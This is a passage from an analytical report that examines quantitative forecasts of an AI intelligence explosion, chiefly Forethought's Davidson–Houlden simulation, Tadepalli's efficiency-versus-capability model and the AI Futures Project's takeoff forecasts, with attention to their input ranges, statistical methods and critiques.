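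The result depends heavily on r. With r at 0.6 and everything else the same, the first year produces only about 1.5 years of progress. With r at 2.4, it produces about ten years of progress, and the software is close to its limit by the end of the year.

### The results

Davidson and Houlden report the share of draws in which a given amount of overall AI progress happens within a short period. For reference, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

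| Progress achieved | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Forethought advises readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. Another table in the paper gives different figures, 56% and 17%, for what seems to be the same one-year baseline, probably because of random variation between runs.

Davidson and Houlden also tested two variants. In one, the company has to shorten its training runs as progress speeds up, which barely changes the results. This partly answers the claim in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that the time needed to complete one feedback loop is a neglected parameter with a large influence on growth. In the other variant, AI's help builds up over five years before full automation. The chance of three years of progress in one year rises only to 59%, but the chance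 of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute this to the higher values of r and more distant limits they used for the earlier starting date. So the chance of an extreme explosion is much more sensitive to the inputs than the chance of a moderate one.

### What the hard limits do

Because the initial speedup is log-uniform, it is as likely to be between 2x and 4x as between 16x and 32x. Its median is 8x and its mean is 10.8x. For r, the share of the range above 1 on a log scale is ln(3.6)/ln(9), or 58%, which is the source of the paper's statement that progress will probably (about 60%) accelerate after the initial jump. This probability can be calculated from the two end points without a simulation.

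No draw has an initial speedup above 32x, although the two-factor formula, with its exponent of 0.7, gives 45x. No draw can produce more than 16 years of progress in total. In 40% of draws, the limit is less than ten years of progress away, so they can't produce ten years of progress in one year, whatever the other inputs are. If the distance to that limit ran uniformly from 10 to 16 years of progress instead of 6 to 16, the chance of ten years of progress in one year would rise from 18% to 30%.

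One of the paper's main conclusions is that progress over a year won't be 30 times faster without a major paradigm shift. This also follows from the input range. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this, explaining that 30 years of progress would need software to improve by 30 factors of ten.

### Inputs that should move together

Davidson and Houlden draw r and p independently, and they describe no link between the other inputs. They defend drawing r and p independently because their best evidence bears on r directly. Since r equals p divided by a measure of how quickly improvements get harder to find, a higher p would imply, given the data on r, that improvements also get harder to find faster.

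That defence doesn't cover r and the distance to the limits. The last adjustment to r assumes that the limits are ten factors of ten away and that r falls steadily on the way there. If the limits were six factors of ten away, the same adjustment would give an r of about 0.85, and if they were 16 away, about 1.4. So if the limits are near, returns are also likely to be too low for acceleration. Sampling the two with this correlation would probably make ten years of progress in one year more likely, because that outcome needs both to be high.

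The initial speedup and r may be linked too, but the direction is unclear. If labour matters more than computing power, both are higher. But AI that can speed up research 30-fold probably had predecessors that sped it up tenfold and used up many of the easy improvements, which would lower r. Davidson and Houlden mention this second effect as a limitation of their main simulation.

### Is the model too elaborate for its evidence?

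Soon after publication, a commenter in an online discussion complained that the paper had far more statistics and formal detail than its evidence justified. The commenter could find no evidence on the limits that determine how big an intelligence explosion might be, and said casual readers would assume that a simulation of its size contained evidence about that size.

Davidson partly agreed. He accepted that the figures for gains beyond the human brain were especially unreliable, since some were guesses by people with relevant expertise, and that he should have made clearer how uncertain they were. The paper now includes a warning that some of the gains could plausibly be larger than its upper estimates. The true uncertainty about the limits is therefore wider than the simulation's range of 6 to 16, which the published probabilities still use.

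He rejected the complaint about complexity, replying that the model has only a few inputs and that looking at each from several angles makes the estimates more robust. He had already chosen ranges, and he thought leaving out the Monte Carlo model would only have made it harder to see what those ranges implied and harder for others to try their own.

Davidson is right that the simulation isn't the problem. Without it, a reader would see the median path's 4.4 years and wouldn't know that 43% of draws fall short of three years. But the critic also makes a fair point that the table of results looks the same whether a range came from data or from a guess. The least certain input also has the most effect on the chance of an extreme outcome.

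### Is the feedback loop too weak?

The model uses a Cobb-Douglas formula, so the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 1. Epoch AI, quoted in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the two may be harder to substitute for each other, citing an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. With that elasticity and equal weights, even infinitely many AI researchers could raise research output only 5.7-fold, less than the median initial speedup. Epoch says nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research.

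Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, argued in September 2026 that the whole loop of AI improving AI is too weak to sustain itself. He calculated that it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to do so, because improving AI has diminishing returns at every step. He expects AI to become able to improve itself without human help, but doubts that this will lead to runaway acceleration without a major conceptual breakthrough.

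In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam takes part of his evidence from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.1. With Davidson and Houlden's p of 0.3, 124 times as much labour would make research 4.2 times as fast. The comparison is rough, because many tokens are used for work other than research and a count of experiments ignores their quality.

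If Naam's "strength" corresponds to r, his estimate puts r between 0.1 and 0.2. Davidson and Houlden's simulation gives these values zero probability, because its lower limit for r is 0.4. In their formula, with r in Naam's range and the other inputs at their medians, the initial 8x speedup would disappear within weeks. Software would double about 2.6 to 4.4 times in the first year, compared with four times a year at the recent pace.

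*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) puts the loop much closer to the threshold. It calculates the strength of a feedback loop by multiplying the elasticities along it. Each elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when the quantity before it in the loop rises by 1%. The paper then adds the separate effect that past improvements have on the difficulty of finding new ones. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the total is above 1, and Davidson and Houlden's median values give 0.3 + 0.75 = 1.05.

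Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual increase since the launch of coding agents is 9% per point, and rising. The threshold is about 1.7 times that estimate, rather than 5 to 10 times. The 9% estimate is for AI that still works alongside people, so it could be right even if r is above 1 after full automation.

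Some direct evidence on r comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three subfields of AI research, though it calls the uncertainty substantial and Davidson is a co-author. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts returns from efficiency close to the threshold.

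Naam calls his figure a tentative calibration. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, one of his supporting arguments was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. Less than six weeks after his essay, METR reported that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. This weakens his argument, but it doesn't show that the loop could sustain itself with fixed computing power.

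### Algorithms that need scale

Estimates of r may also be biased. Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. But many algorithms help more as training runs get larger, so some of the measured growth in efficiency may be due to extra computing power. That source of growth would largely disappear in a software intelligence explosion.

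Davidson (2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate the problem in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A new design might make training only 1.1 times as efficient at the scale where researchers discover it, but four times as efficient after training runs have grown a thousandfold. Someone estimating the gain at the larger scale would attribute the full 4x to the algorithm.

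Davidson accepts that this bias inflates r but thinks the effect is small, because he guesses that AI companies compare algorithms every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. In his example, a company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ to match the result, so the apparent gain is 3.3x. To measure the gain relevant to an explosion, the company should instead test the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations. If the older algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5x.

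This modest correction could matter when r is near the threshold of 1. Growth rates depend on logarithms, and ln(2.5)/ln(3.3) is about 0.76, so the correction cuts r by roughly a quarter. Applying it to the whole range in the simulation would lower the median r from 1.2 to 0.91 and the chance that r exceeds 1 from 58% to 46%.

Davidson and Houlden's range shouldn't be reduced by the full amount, however, because their chain already includes a factor of 9/16 to account for the fixed scale of hardware. They based this factor on two estimates for image recognition, in which efficiency doubled every 9 months by the usual method and every 16 months when capability was held fixed. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether that reduction is too large or too small for today's language models, and Davidson has asked the companies to publish the data needed for the corrected calculation.

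## Tadepalli's simulation of whether AI progress can sustain itself

Critics complained that readers couldn't tell which of Forethought's ranges came from data. In October 2026, Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, an AI governance research group, built a simulation almost entirely from published growth rates. His paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, examines whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of computers and human researchers. That requires two conditions, and both hold in 49% of the simulation's draws.

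### Efficiency and capability

Most models of this feedback loop measure research in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The usual formula implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

His model therefore separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power on tasks it can already perform. Capability is the share of research tasks it can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the automated workforce doesn't grow, because the same computing power has to cover more tasks.

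Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Capability returns are defined in the same way, but what doubles is the ceiling that human-only tasks put on research output. Progress sustains its own acceleration only if both returns exceed 1, so the smaller one decides the outcome. The formulas are

efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = (k × s × g_h) / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

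| Symbol | Input | Baseline | Range | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν | Growth of efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | Log-normal |
| g_R | Growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | Log-uniform |
| g_h | Growth of time horizons | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | Log-normal |
| s | Share of horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | Uniform |
| k | How quickly long tasks become rare | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | Log-uniform |
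| σ | Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | Uniform |

The three growth rates are continuous yearly rates, so a rate of 0.92 means that efficiency multiplies by e^0.92, or about 2.5, each year. The log-normal ranges contain 95% of the draws, and no draws fall outside the other ranges.

The capability formula starts from METR's finding that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which gives the rate of 1.93. Multiplying by s removes the growth that came from larger training runs. The input k converts growth in the time horizon into the share of research work that is automated. With k at 1.31, each doubling automates 60% of the work that people still do.

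The two least certain capability inputs are k and σ. Tadepalli estimated k from METR's timings of people doing tasks, but only 15 of the tasks took more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. Fitting the same curve only to tasks longer than one hour lowers k from 1.31 to 0.52, and each doubling would then automate only 30% of the remaining work. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research tasks, so its baseline value comes from an economic model of automation.

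### Results of 200,000 draws

| | Baseline | Median draw | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The first row is easy to check by hand. Efficiency growth has a log standard deviation of 0.40. Staff growth is log-uniform, so its log standard deviation is ln(1.15/0.64)/3.46, or 0.17. Log variances add when independent quantities are multiplied or divided, so the ratio has a log standard deviation of √(0.40² + 0.17²) = 0.43. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the median, a factor of about 2.3, which gives 0.46 to 2.5. This matches the simulation apart from rounding.

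In the second row, the median draw is far below the baseline because the baselines of k and σ are above the middle of their ranges. The median for k is √(0.52 × 1.87) = 0.99, compared with a baseline of 1.31, which lowers capability returns by a quarter. The midpoint for σ is 0.415, so the formula divides by 0.585 instead of the baseline's 0.39, and the result falls by another third. The midpoint for s is slightly above its baseline, which raises the result by about a tenth. Together these changes lower the result from 3.45 to about 1.9, and the skewed effect of σ raises the median to 2.01.

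Capability clears the threshold by a wider margin in the baseline than it typically does in the draws. If capability returns had a median of 3.45 and the same spread, both returns would exceed 1 in about 55% of draws instead of 49%.

The median of the smaller return is below 1 even though each return has a median above 1. The smaller return exceeds 1 only when both do. Efficiency returns exceed 1 in 56% of draws, but capability returns fall short in an eighth of those, which leaves 49%, less than half. Tadepalli sees no meaningful difference between 0.99 and 1.07 with data this uncertain. He puts more trust in the result that efficiency returns are the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

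### A shared denominator

Tadepalli draws the six inputs independently, but the two returns are not independent because both are divided by the same value of g_R, the growth rate of research staff. A draw in which staff grew slowly therefore raises both returns.

This has little effect on the headline result. If the two returns were independent, both would exceed 1 in 56% × 85% = 48% of draws, compared with 49% in the simulation. Staff growth has a narrow range, so it produces a correlation of only about 0.1 between the logarithms of the returns. Even extreme dependence couldn't change the result much, because with separate shares of 56% and 85%, the share of draws where both exceed 1 must lie between 41% and 56%.

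A wrong value for the denominator would matter more, because it would scale both returns by the same factor. The baseline of 0.86 comes from headcounts at leading AI companies since late 2022. The top of the range, 1.15, comes from also counting computing power for experiments as a research input, but the bottom mirrors the top and has no source of its own. According to the paper's appendix, research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by about 23% a year. That is a rate of 0.21, far below the range, and using it would raise efficiency returns to 4.4.

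The periods also differ, since some of the efficiency estimates go back to 2012 and the staff figures start a decade later. If staff grew more slowly in the earlier years, dividing by the later rate makes the returns look too low. But computing power and help from AI also grew during these periods, and leaving them out of the denominator makes the returns look too high. Tadepalli acknowledges both problems.

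The simulation also leaves out a link between the software share s and efficiency growth, which both depend on how fast algorithms improve. Tadepalli draws the inputs independently because, he says, they come from unrelated data, but one of his cross-checks on s uses an estimate that also goes into g_ν. Linking the two would make both returns high in the same draws more often.

### Four estimates of efficiency growth

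The input that matters most, g_ν, combines four published estimates. Tadepalli gives half the weight to a rate of 1.17 from *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025). They tracked the price of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Adjusted for cheaper hardware, the price fell by a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75.

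That estimate uses 35 price records, for models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. With all 72 records for open-weight models, the yearly factor is 0.85, which implies that efficiency got slightly worse, because the price of a given score fell more slowly than the price of hardware. The researchers prefer the smaller sample because buyers who care about cost would choose from it, and many of the other models were built for different goals, such as speed. But the interval allows only for error within the chosen sample, and the choice of sample determines whether the estimate shows an improvement in efficiency.

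The other three estimates concern the computing power needed for training, and each gets a weight of one sixth. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the amount needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023, a rate of 0.99. A similar study of image recognition gives 0.92, and the fourth rate is only 0.09.

The weighted average of the four sources' estimates is 0.92. Tadepalli gives the combined distribution a log standard deviation of 0.40, the weighted average of the sources' log standard deviations. The resulting 95% range, 0.42 to 2.02, excludes one source's estimate of 0.09, which has a sixth of the weight. Under this distribution, the chance of a rate of 0.09 or lower is less than one in 100 million.

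### Averages and mixtures

Tadepalli calls this method a linear pool, but forecasters normally use that term for a mixture, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) do in *Forecast combinations*. To sample from a mixture, an analyst picks a source at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and then draws a value from that source's distribution. The variance of a mixture is the average variance of the sources plus a term that grows as their means move further apart.

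On a log scale, the four sources have an average variance of about 0.17, and the disagreement between them adds another 0.87. The mixture's log standard deviation is therefore about 1.02, compared with 0.40 in the simulation. Averaging the standard deviations keeps the uncertainty within each source but discards the disagreement between sources, which contributes about five times as much variance.

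Tadepalli's method is closer to quantile averaging, which averages the sources' values at each percentile. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) contrasts this with mixing, which gives a wider distribution that can have several peaks. Averaging the quantiles of these four sources gives a 95% range of about 0.40 to 2.12, almost the same as Tadepalli's.

The next table compares his result with two alternatives calculated for this report. One replaces the ordinary average of the four rates with their geometric mean, 0.71, and keeps the same spread. The other uses a true mixture. Both keep the same sources, weights and remaining inputs.

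| | Ordinary average (Tadepalli) | Geometric mean | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.83 | 1.11 |
| 95% interval | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.35 to 1.95 | 0.07 to 3.1 |
| Efficiency returns below 0.5 | 4% | 12% | 19% |
| Efficiency returns above 1 | 56% | 34% | 57% |
| Efficiency returns above 2 | 8% | 2% | 13% |
| Both returns above 1 | 49% | 30% | 50% |

Using the mixture instead of the ordinary average hardly changes the headline share. In the ordinary average, the low source lowers every draw a little, while the mixture puts a sixth of the draws far below the threshold of 1 and leaves the rest higher. These two effects almost cancel, but only near the threshold. Efficiency returns below 0.5, which would make progress fade quickly, are nearly five times as common with the mixture.

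Using the geometric mean would change the headline share much more, cutting it from 49% to 30%. Forecasters often average this way, on a log scale, when they work with factors that multiply. Tadepalli rejected a related method, log-linear pooling, because it gives more weight to sources with narrow intervals, and the source with the low estimate reports no interval. Its weight would depend on an interval borrowed from another study. A geometric mean with fixed weights avoids that problem, but it is very sensitive to a single low value.

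Whether a mixture is the better method depends on why the sources disagree. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) shows mathematically that mixing forecasts with realistic uncertainty produces a distribution that is too wide. But Wang and colleagues note that mixing can improve overconfident forecasts.

### Why one rate is so low

The rate of 0.09 comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the computing power that notable models typically used in 2023. In the current version of the paper, the innovations they studied made training 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Most of that gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. The larger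 was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Improvements that help equally at every size contributed only a factor of 2.6, which works out to a rate of 0.09 a year over the 11 years.

So this source measures one part of the progress, while the other three measure all of it. The full factor of 3,360 corresponds to a rate of 0.74. Using 0.74 instead of 0.09 would raise the average to 1.03 and efficiency returns to about 1.2. Both returns would then exceed 1 in about 57% of draws.

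One argument for still including the low figure is that gains that depend on ever larger training runs would stop if computing power stopped growing. But 0.09 is probably too low even for that case. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was about 77 times as efficient as its predecessor at the scale of 2017, and a company whose computers stayed at that scale would have kept this gain. At a very small scale, they think total progress over the period might have been 20-fold, or about 0.3 a year.

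The disagreement therefore partly reflects structural uncertainty about which past gains would continue with fixed computing power. An average of 0.92 describes neither the case where nearly all those gains would continue nor the case where most would stop. Running the simulation once for each case would be more informative than any method of pooling the four rates.

### Which input matters most

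Tadepalli calculates Sobol indices to find out which inputs the result depends on. He scores each draw 1 if both returns exceed 1 and 0 if not. When a share p of draws score 1, the variance of the scores is p(1 − p), here 0.49 × 0.51 ≈ 0.25. An input's Sobol index is the share of this variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned only that input's true value.

For example, among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, none score 1, so learning that growth was this slow would remove all the variance. Among the fastest fifth, 85% score 1, and the remaining variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.13, about half the original. Averaged over all possible values, learning the rate of efficiency growth removes 45% of the variance.

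Research staff growth comes next, with an index of 11%. No other input exceeds 2%, and learning the values of all five inputs other than efficiency growth would remove only 24% of the uncertainty. Interactions between inputs account for the remaining 31%. For example, if efficiency grew at a rate of 0.9, the outcome would still depend on whether staff grew faster or slower than that.

An input can have a low index and still be very uncertain. The elasticity σ has an index of only 2%, although varying it alone across its range can change capability returns almost sixfold. Its index is low because capability is seldom the smaller return, so even large changes in σ rarely alter the outcome.

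The indices also depend on the ranges in the input table. With the mixture, the index for efficiency growth would rise from 45% to roughly 50%. An input that the model leaves out has no index, however much it matters. Sobol indices are a good guide to which of the model's inputs to measure next, and here they support Tadepalli's call for better data on efficiency at leading AI companies.

### A share of draws, not a probability

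The 49% is the share of draws from distributions that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and he warns that it "is not the probability" of a software intelligence explosion. He adds that even someone who took the model literally couldn't get a precise probability from such noisy data, which mostly describe the past. In his conclusion, he is less careful and calls the 49% a "likelihood".

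The warning also matters for policy. According to the paper, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% from the baseline of 1.07 would rule out an explosion in the model. At the top of the 95% interval, the cut would have to be 60%, and in 44% of draws efficiency returns are already below 1, so no cut is needed.

The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, which Tadepalli names as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues say the limited data suggest that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as training runs grow, and nobody knows whether they do. The model could also understate the chance of an explosion, because it would count AI that chose research directions better than any person only as an efficiency gain. Some forecasters expect this ability to drive much of the acceleration.

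The 49% also does not indicate how fast or how large an explosion would be. The simulation counts a draw as an explosion if progress eventually keeps accelerating, however slightly. With the smaller return at its baseline of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research would in the long run make progress only about 5% faster, while at 2.21, the top of its interval, each doubling would make progress 2.3 times as fast.

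## The AI Futures Project's forecasts of accelerating AI research

Unlike Tadepalli's simulation, the AI Futures Project's forecasts give dates, and the group has publicly revised these forecasts several times. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027, along with the forecasts behind it. In the takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how quickly AI would improve once it could do all the coding at a leading AI company.

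They assumed that the company would reach this first milestone, a "superhuman coder", in March 2027, and that its computing power for training would not increase after that. For each gap between milestones, they estimated how long human researchers alone would need to cross it, and how much AI would speed up software progress at the start and end of the gap.

| Milestone | Speedup of software progress | Human-only years to the next milestone (80% range) | Projected date (80% range) |
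|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best human coder, but faster and cheaper | 5x | 15% chance of 0, otherwise 4 (1.5 to 10) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all AI research | 25x | 19 (2.3 to 380) | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: vastly better than the best human researchers | 250x | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
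| Superintelligence: much better than the best humans at every cognitive task | 2,000x | | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

The ranges for human-only time widen greatly from one gap to the next, mostly because of the formula. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that humans would have done about 10 years' worth of research by the time AI matched a median researcher at the company, and would need another 5 years (80% range 1 to 25) to make it match the best researcher. In the central case, cumulative research therefore grows from 10 years to 15, a factor of 1.5. They define the next gap as twice as large, so cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 1.5², from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 more years. Replacing the 5 years with 1 and 25 gives 2.3 and 394 years for this second gap, close to the ends of the published range.

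### Crossing one gap by hand

AI improves during each gap, so the speedup rises along the way. The simulation interpolates geometrically, which means that equal amounts of progress multiply the speedup by equal ratios. If the speedup is a at the start of a gap and b at the end, then after a share f of the work it is

a × (b/a)^f.

The speedup rises from 5x at the superhuman coder to 25x at the superhuman AI researcher. The median estimate for this gap is four years of human-only work, so each year's worth of that work multiplies the speedup by 5^(1/4), or about 1.5.

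| Human-only year of work | Speedup | Calendar days needed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5x to 7.5x | 60 |
| Second | 7.5x to 11.2x | 40 |
| Third | 11.2x to 16.7x | 27 |
| Fourth | 16.7x to 25x | 18 |

The total is 145 days, or 0.40 years. For a gap of H human-only years, the general formula is

calendar years = H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a).

The simulation's median for this gap is slightly shorter, at 0.3 years, because 15% of draws skip the gap. For the other two gaps, the formula gives 0.30 and 0.16 years, the same as the simulation's medians.

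Those three medians add up to about nine months, but the median date for superintelligence is 13 months after the superhuman coder. Each gap has a long upper tail, and the median of a sum of such quantities is usually higher than the sum of their medians.

### Speedups without ranges

The simulation draws the human-only times at random but holds the four speedups fixed. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they lacked time to model uncertainty over the speedups. Halving all four would double the time to cross every gap, and the published dates don't account for this uncertainty.

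They did put a range on one of the speedups while choosing its value. For the superhuman coder, they multiplied five factors:

- moving computing power quickly between projects (1.5x to 3x)
- running smaller experiments (1.2x to 2x)
- wasting less computing power (1.2x to 2x)
- running more elaborate experiments (1.1x to 1.5x)
- a penalty because copies of one AI share the same blind spots (0.8x to 1x)

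The result was 5.8x, with a 90% interval from 3.4x to 10x, and the log-normal formulas give the same figures. The forecasters called this spread "within-model uncertainty", said their actual uncertainty was larger, and settled on an estimate of 5x.

The same method gave a speedup of 417x for the superhuman AI researcher, with a 90% interval from 130x to 1,900x. The AI Futures Project's forecasters felt this was too high. Two other estimates, based mainly on surveys of AI researchers, gave 26x and 24x, so they chose 25x, less than a fifth of the first interval's lower bound. Trusting their judgement over the product of their own ranges seems reasonable, since small overestimates in many factors compound. They also treated the 417x as a reason to lower the coder's speedup.

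The choice matters less for the first gap than readers might expect from the size of the speedups. Using 417x at the end of that gap would shorten the crossing only from 0.40 years to 0.18, because the early, slow part takes up most of the time.

### A curve that reaches infinity

A companion model estimated when the superhuman coder would arrive, partly by extending METR's time horizons. In June 2025, a computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticized it at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025).

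The main target was a "superexponential" curve, which the forecasters gave about 40% probability. The time horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, then each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite at that point, whatever its starting value.

The starting horizon hardly affects when the curve reaches a given threshold, either. Lifland required a time horizon of 10 years for a superhuman coder. At 2,000 working hours a year, getting there from 15 minutes takes about 16 doublings, or 37 months on this curve. Starting from 15 nanoseconds adds 36 doublings but only eight months. A Reddit user tried the 15-nanosecond start in the published code, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026. The median moved to 2035 because most draws used other curves.

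The 10% figure matters much more, since a value of 5% would move the point where the curve reaches infinity from 45 months to 90. The original model gave this figure no range. titotal also found that the forecasters had fitted a curve to scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, but that the simulation instead used dates they had chosen by judgement. One forecaster's most likely date fell well outside the fitted curve's 80% interval.

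The model also fitted the past poorly. It used the same kind of geometric interpolation for AI's speedup of research, and extending the formula backwards makes the speedup fall below 1x. It implied that progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, while one of the forecasters estimated the effect of AI tools on algorithmic progress at 3% to 30%. Two three-parameter curves that titotal fitted to METR's data matched it almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

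Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, agreed that a graph they had publicised didn't represent a typical run of the model, and dropped one of their arguments for the superexponential curve. Lifland had already written an updated version of the model, which gave the 10% figure a range and moved the median arrival of the superhuman coder to 2029 or 2030, depending on the method.

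They disagreed on the main point. Lifland argued that nobody has data on every factor that matters, and a forecaster should estimate the missing ones by judgement. Leaving out AI's help with research, for example, amounts to assuming it is zero. This is a good reason to include uncertain factors, but it doesn't solve the problem of the two curves. If the data can't distinguish between them, the forecast depends on which one the forecaster finds plausible, and a range for one curve's parameters doesn't show that.

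### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the project replaced both models with a single one, the AI Futures Model. It tracks two skills, coding and "research taste", the ability to choose research directions, design experiments and learn from them. It also accounts for computing power for experiments and for improvements becoming harder to find. Its first major milestone is an "automated coder", which could replace a company's whole coding staff.

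With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 on the old superexponential curve to December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller estimated speedup from AI before the milestone. Updated inputs, slower growth in staff and computing power, and the need for computing power to run experiments added about a year each. The old formula had assumed that if AI permanently doubled research speed, software would improve twice as fast forever. The old code also had an interpolation bug.

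The forecasters say that these modelling changes affected their views more than new evidence did. In January 2026 The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported the later dates as a delay and quoted Kokotajlo saying that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. Slower progress was part of the reason for the later dates, but much of the change came from correcting the formula.

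METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reached a similar date with far fewer inputs, which it sampled independently from triangular distributions. The agreement is weaker evidence for that date than it seems, because METR's figures for computing power after 2030 approximate those in the AI Futures Model.

### Model output and the forecasters' own views

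The project publishes the model's output for each forecaster's chosen inputs alongside that forecaster's overall uncertainty, which it calls an "all-things-considered" view.

| Forecaster and date | Quantity | Model output | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Median date of automated coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| | 90th percentile for automated coder | 2062 | 2085 |
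| | Superintelligence within one year of automated coder | 26% | 30% |
| | Superintelligence within three years of automated coder | 43% | 60% |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Median date of automated coder | 2029 | 2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
| | Automated coder by January 2035 | Nearly 90% | 80% |

Lifland forecast a later date than the model did, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. He had made the same adjustment to the previous model, moving its forecast from December 2028 to 2030, and thought the later date had turned out to be closer. He also suspected that a shortage of training data would slow progress. He expected progress after the automated coder arrives to be faster than in the model, which leaves out AI's help with designing and making computer chips.

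Lifland's adjustments therefore shift the distribution as well as widen it. Kokotajlo moved his dates back a year and added probability at both ends. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August 2026, thought the model's percentages were too confident. He made some of his adjustments inside the simulation, giving each draw a 25% chance of a minimum takeoff of six months, to allow for bottlenecks the model might have missed.

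*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the project's last update before METR's assessment of Anthropic, set the ability needed for an automated coder in three ways, using time horizons, company revenue and how much AI speeds up coding. The simplest version of the third method assumes that the speedup minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current speedup of 2x, a required speedup of 20x for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028.

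Subtracting one makes the result very sensitive to small speedups. Kokotajlo considered 1.04x a rough lower bound for the current speedup. Starting from 1.04x, the same calculation gives 44 months and a date in 2030.

The three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him slightly more confident. But all three feed into the same model of how research speeds up, and he chose the inputs for each. An error in the part of the model they share would not have made their dates differ. The update also mentions that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

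### Replacing one input

Research taste is among the most important inputs and had been estimated by judgement. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure part of it by giving 20 AI models eight research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The AI under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran the code so that differences in coding ability wouldn't affect the scores. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions.

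Each AI's score is how many times less computing power it needed than the best expert to reach the same result. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3x (95% interval 1.15x to 4.37x). Scores doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

The AI Futures Model expresses improvement in taste relative to general ability. Under Kokotajlo's August 2026 inputs, taste doubles about every 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jaffe and Sherburn measured a doubling every 4.6 points since December 2025. They ran 10,000 simulations of the model with this rate, keeping Kokotajlo's other inputs unchanged.

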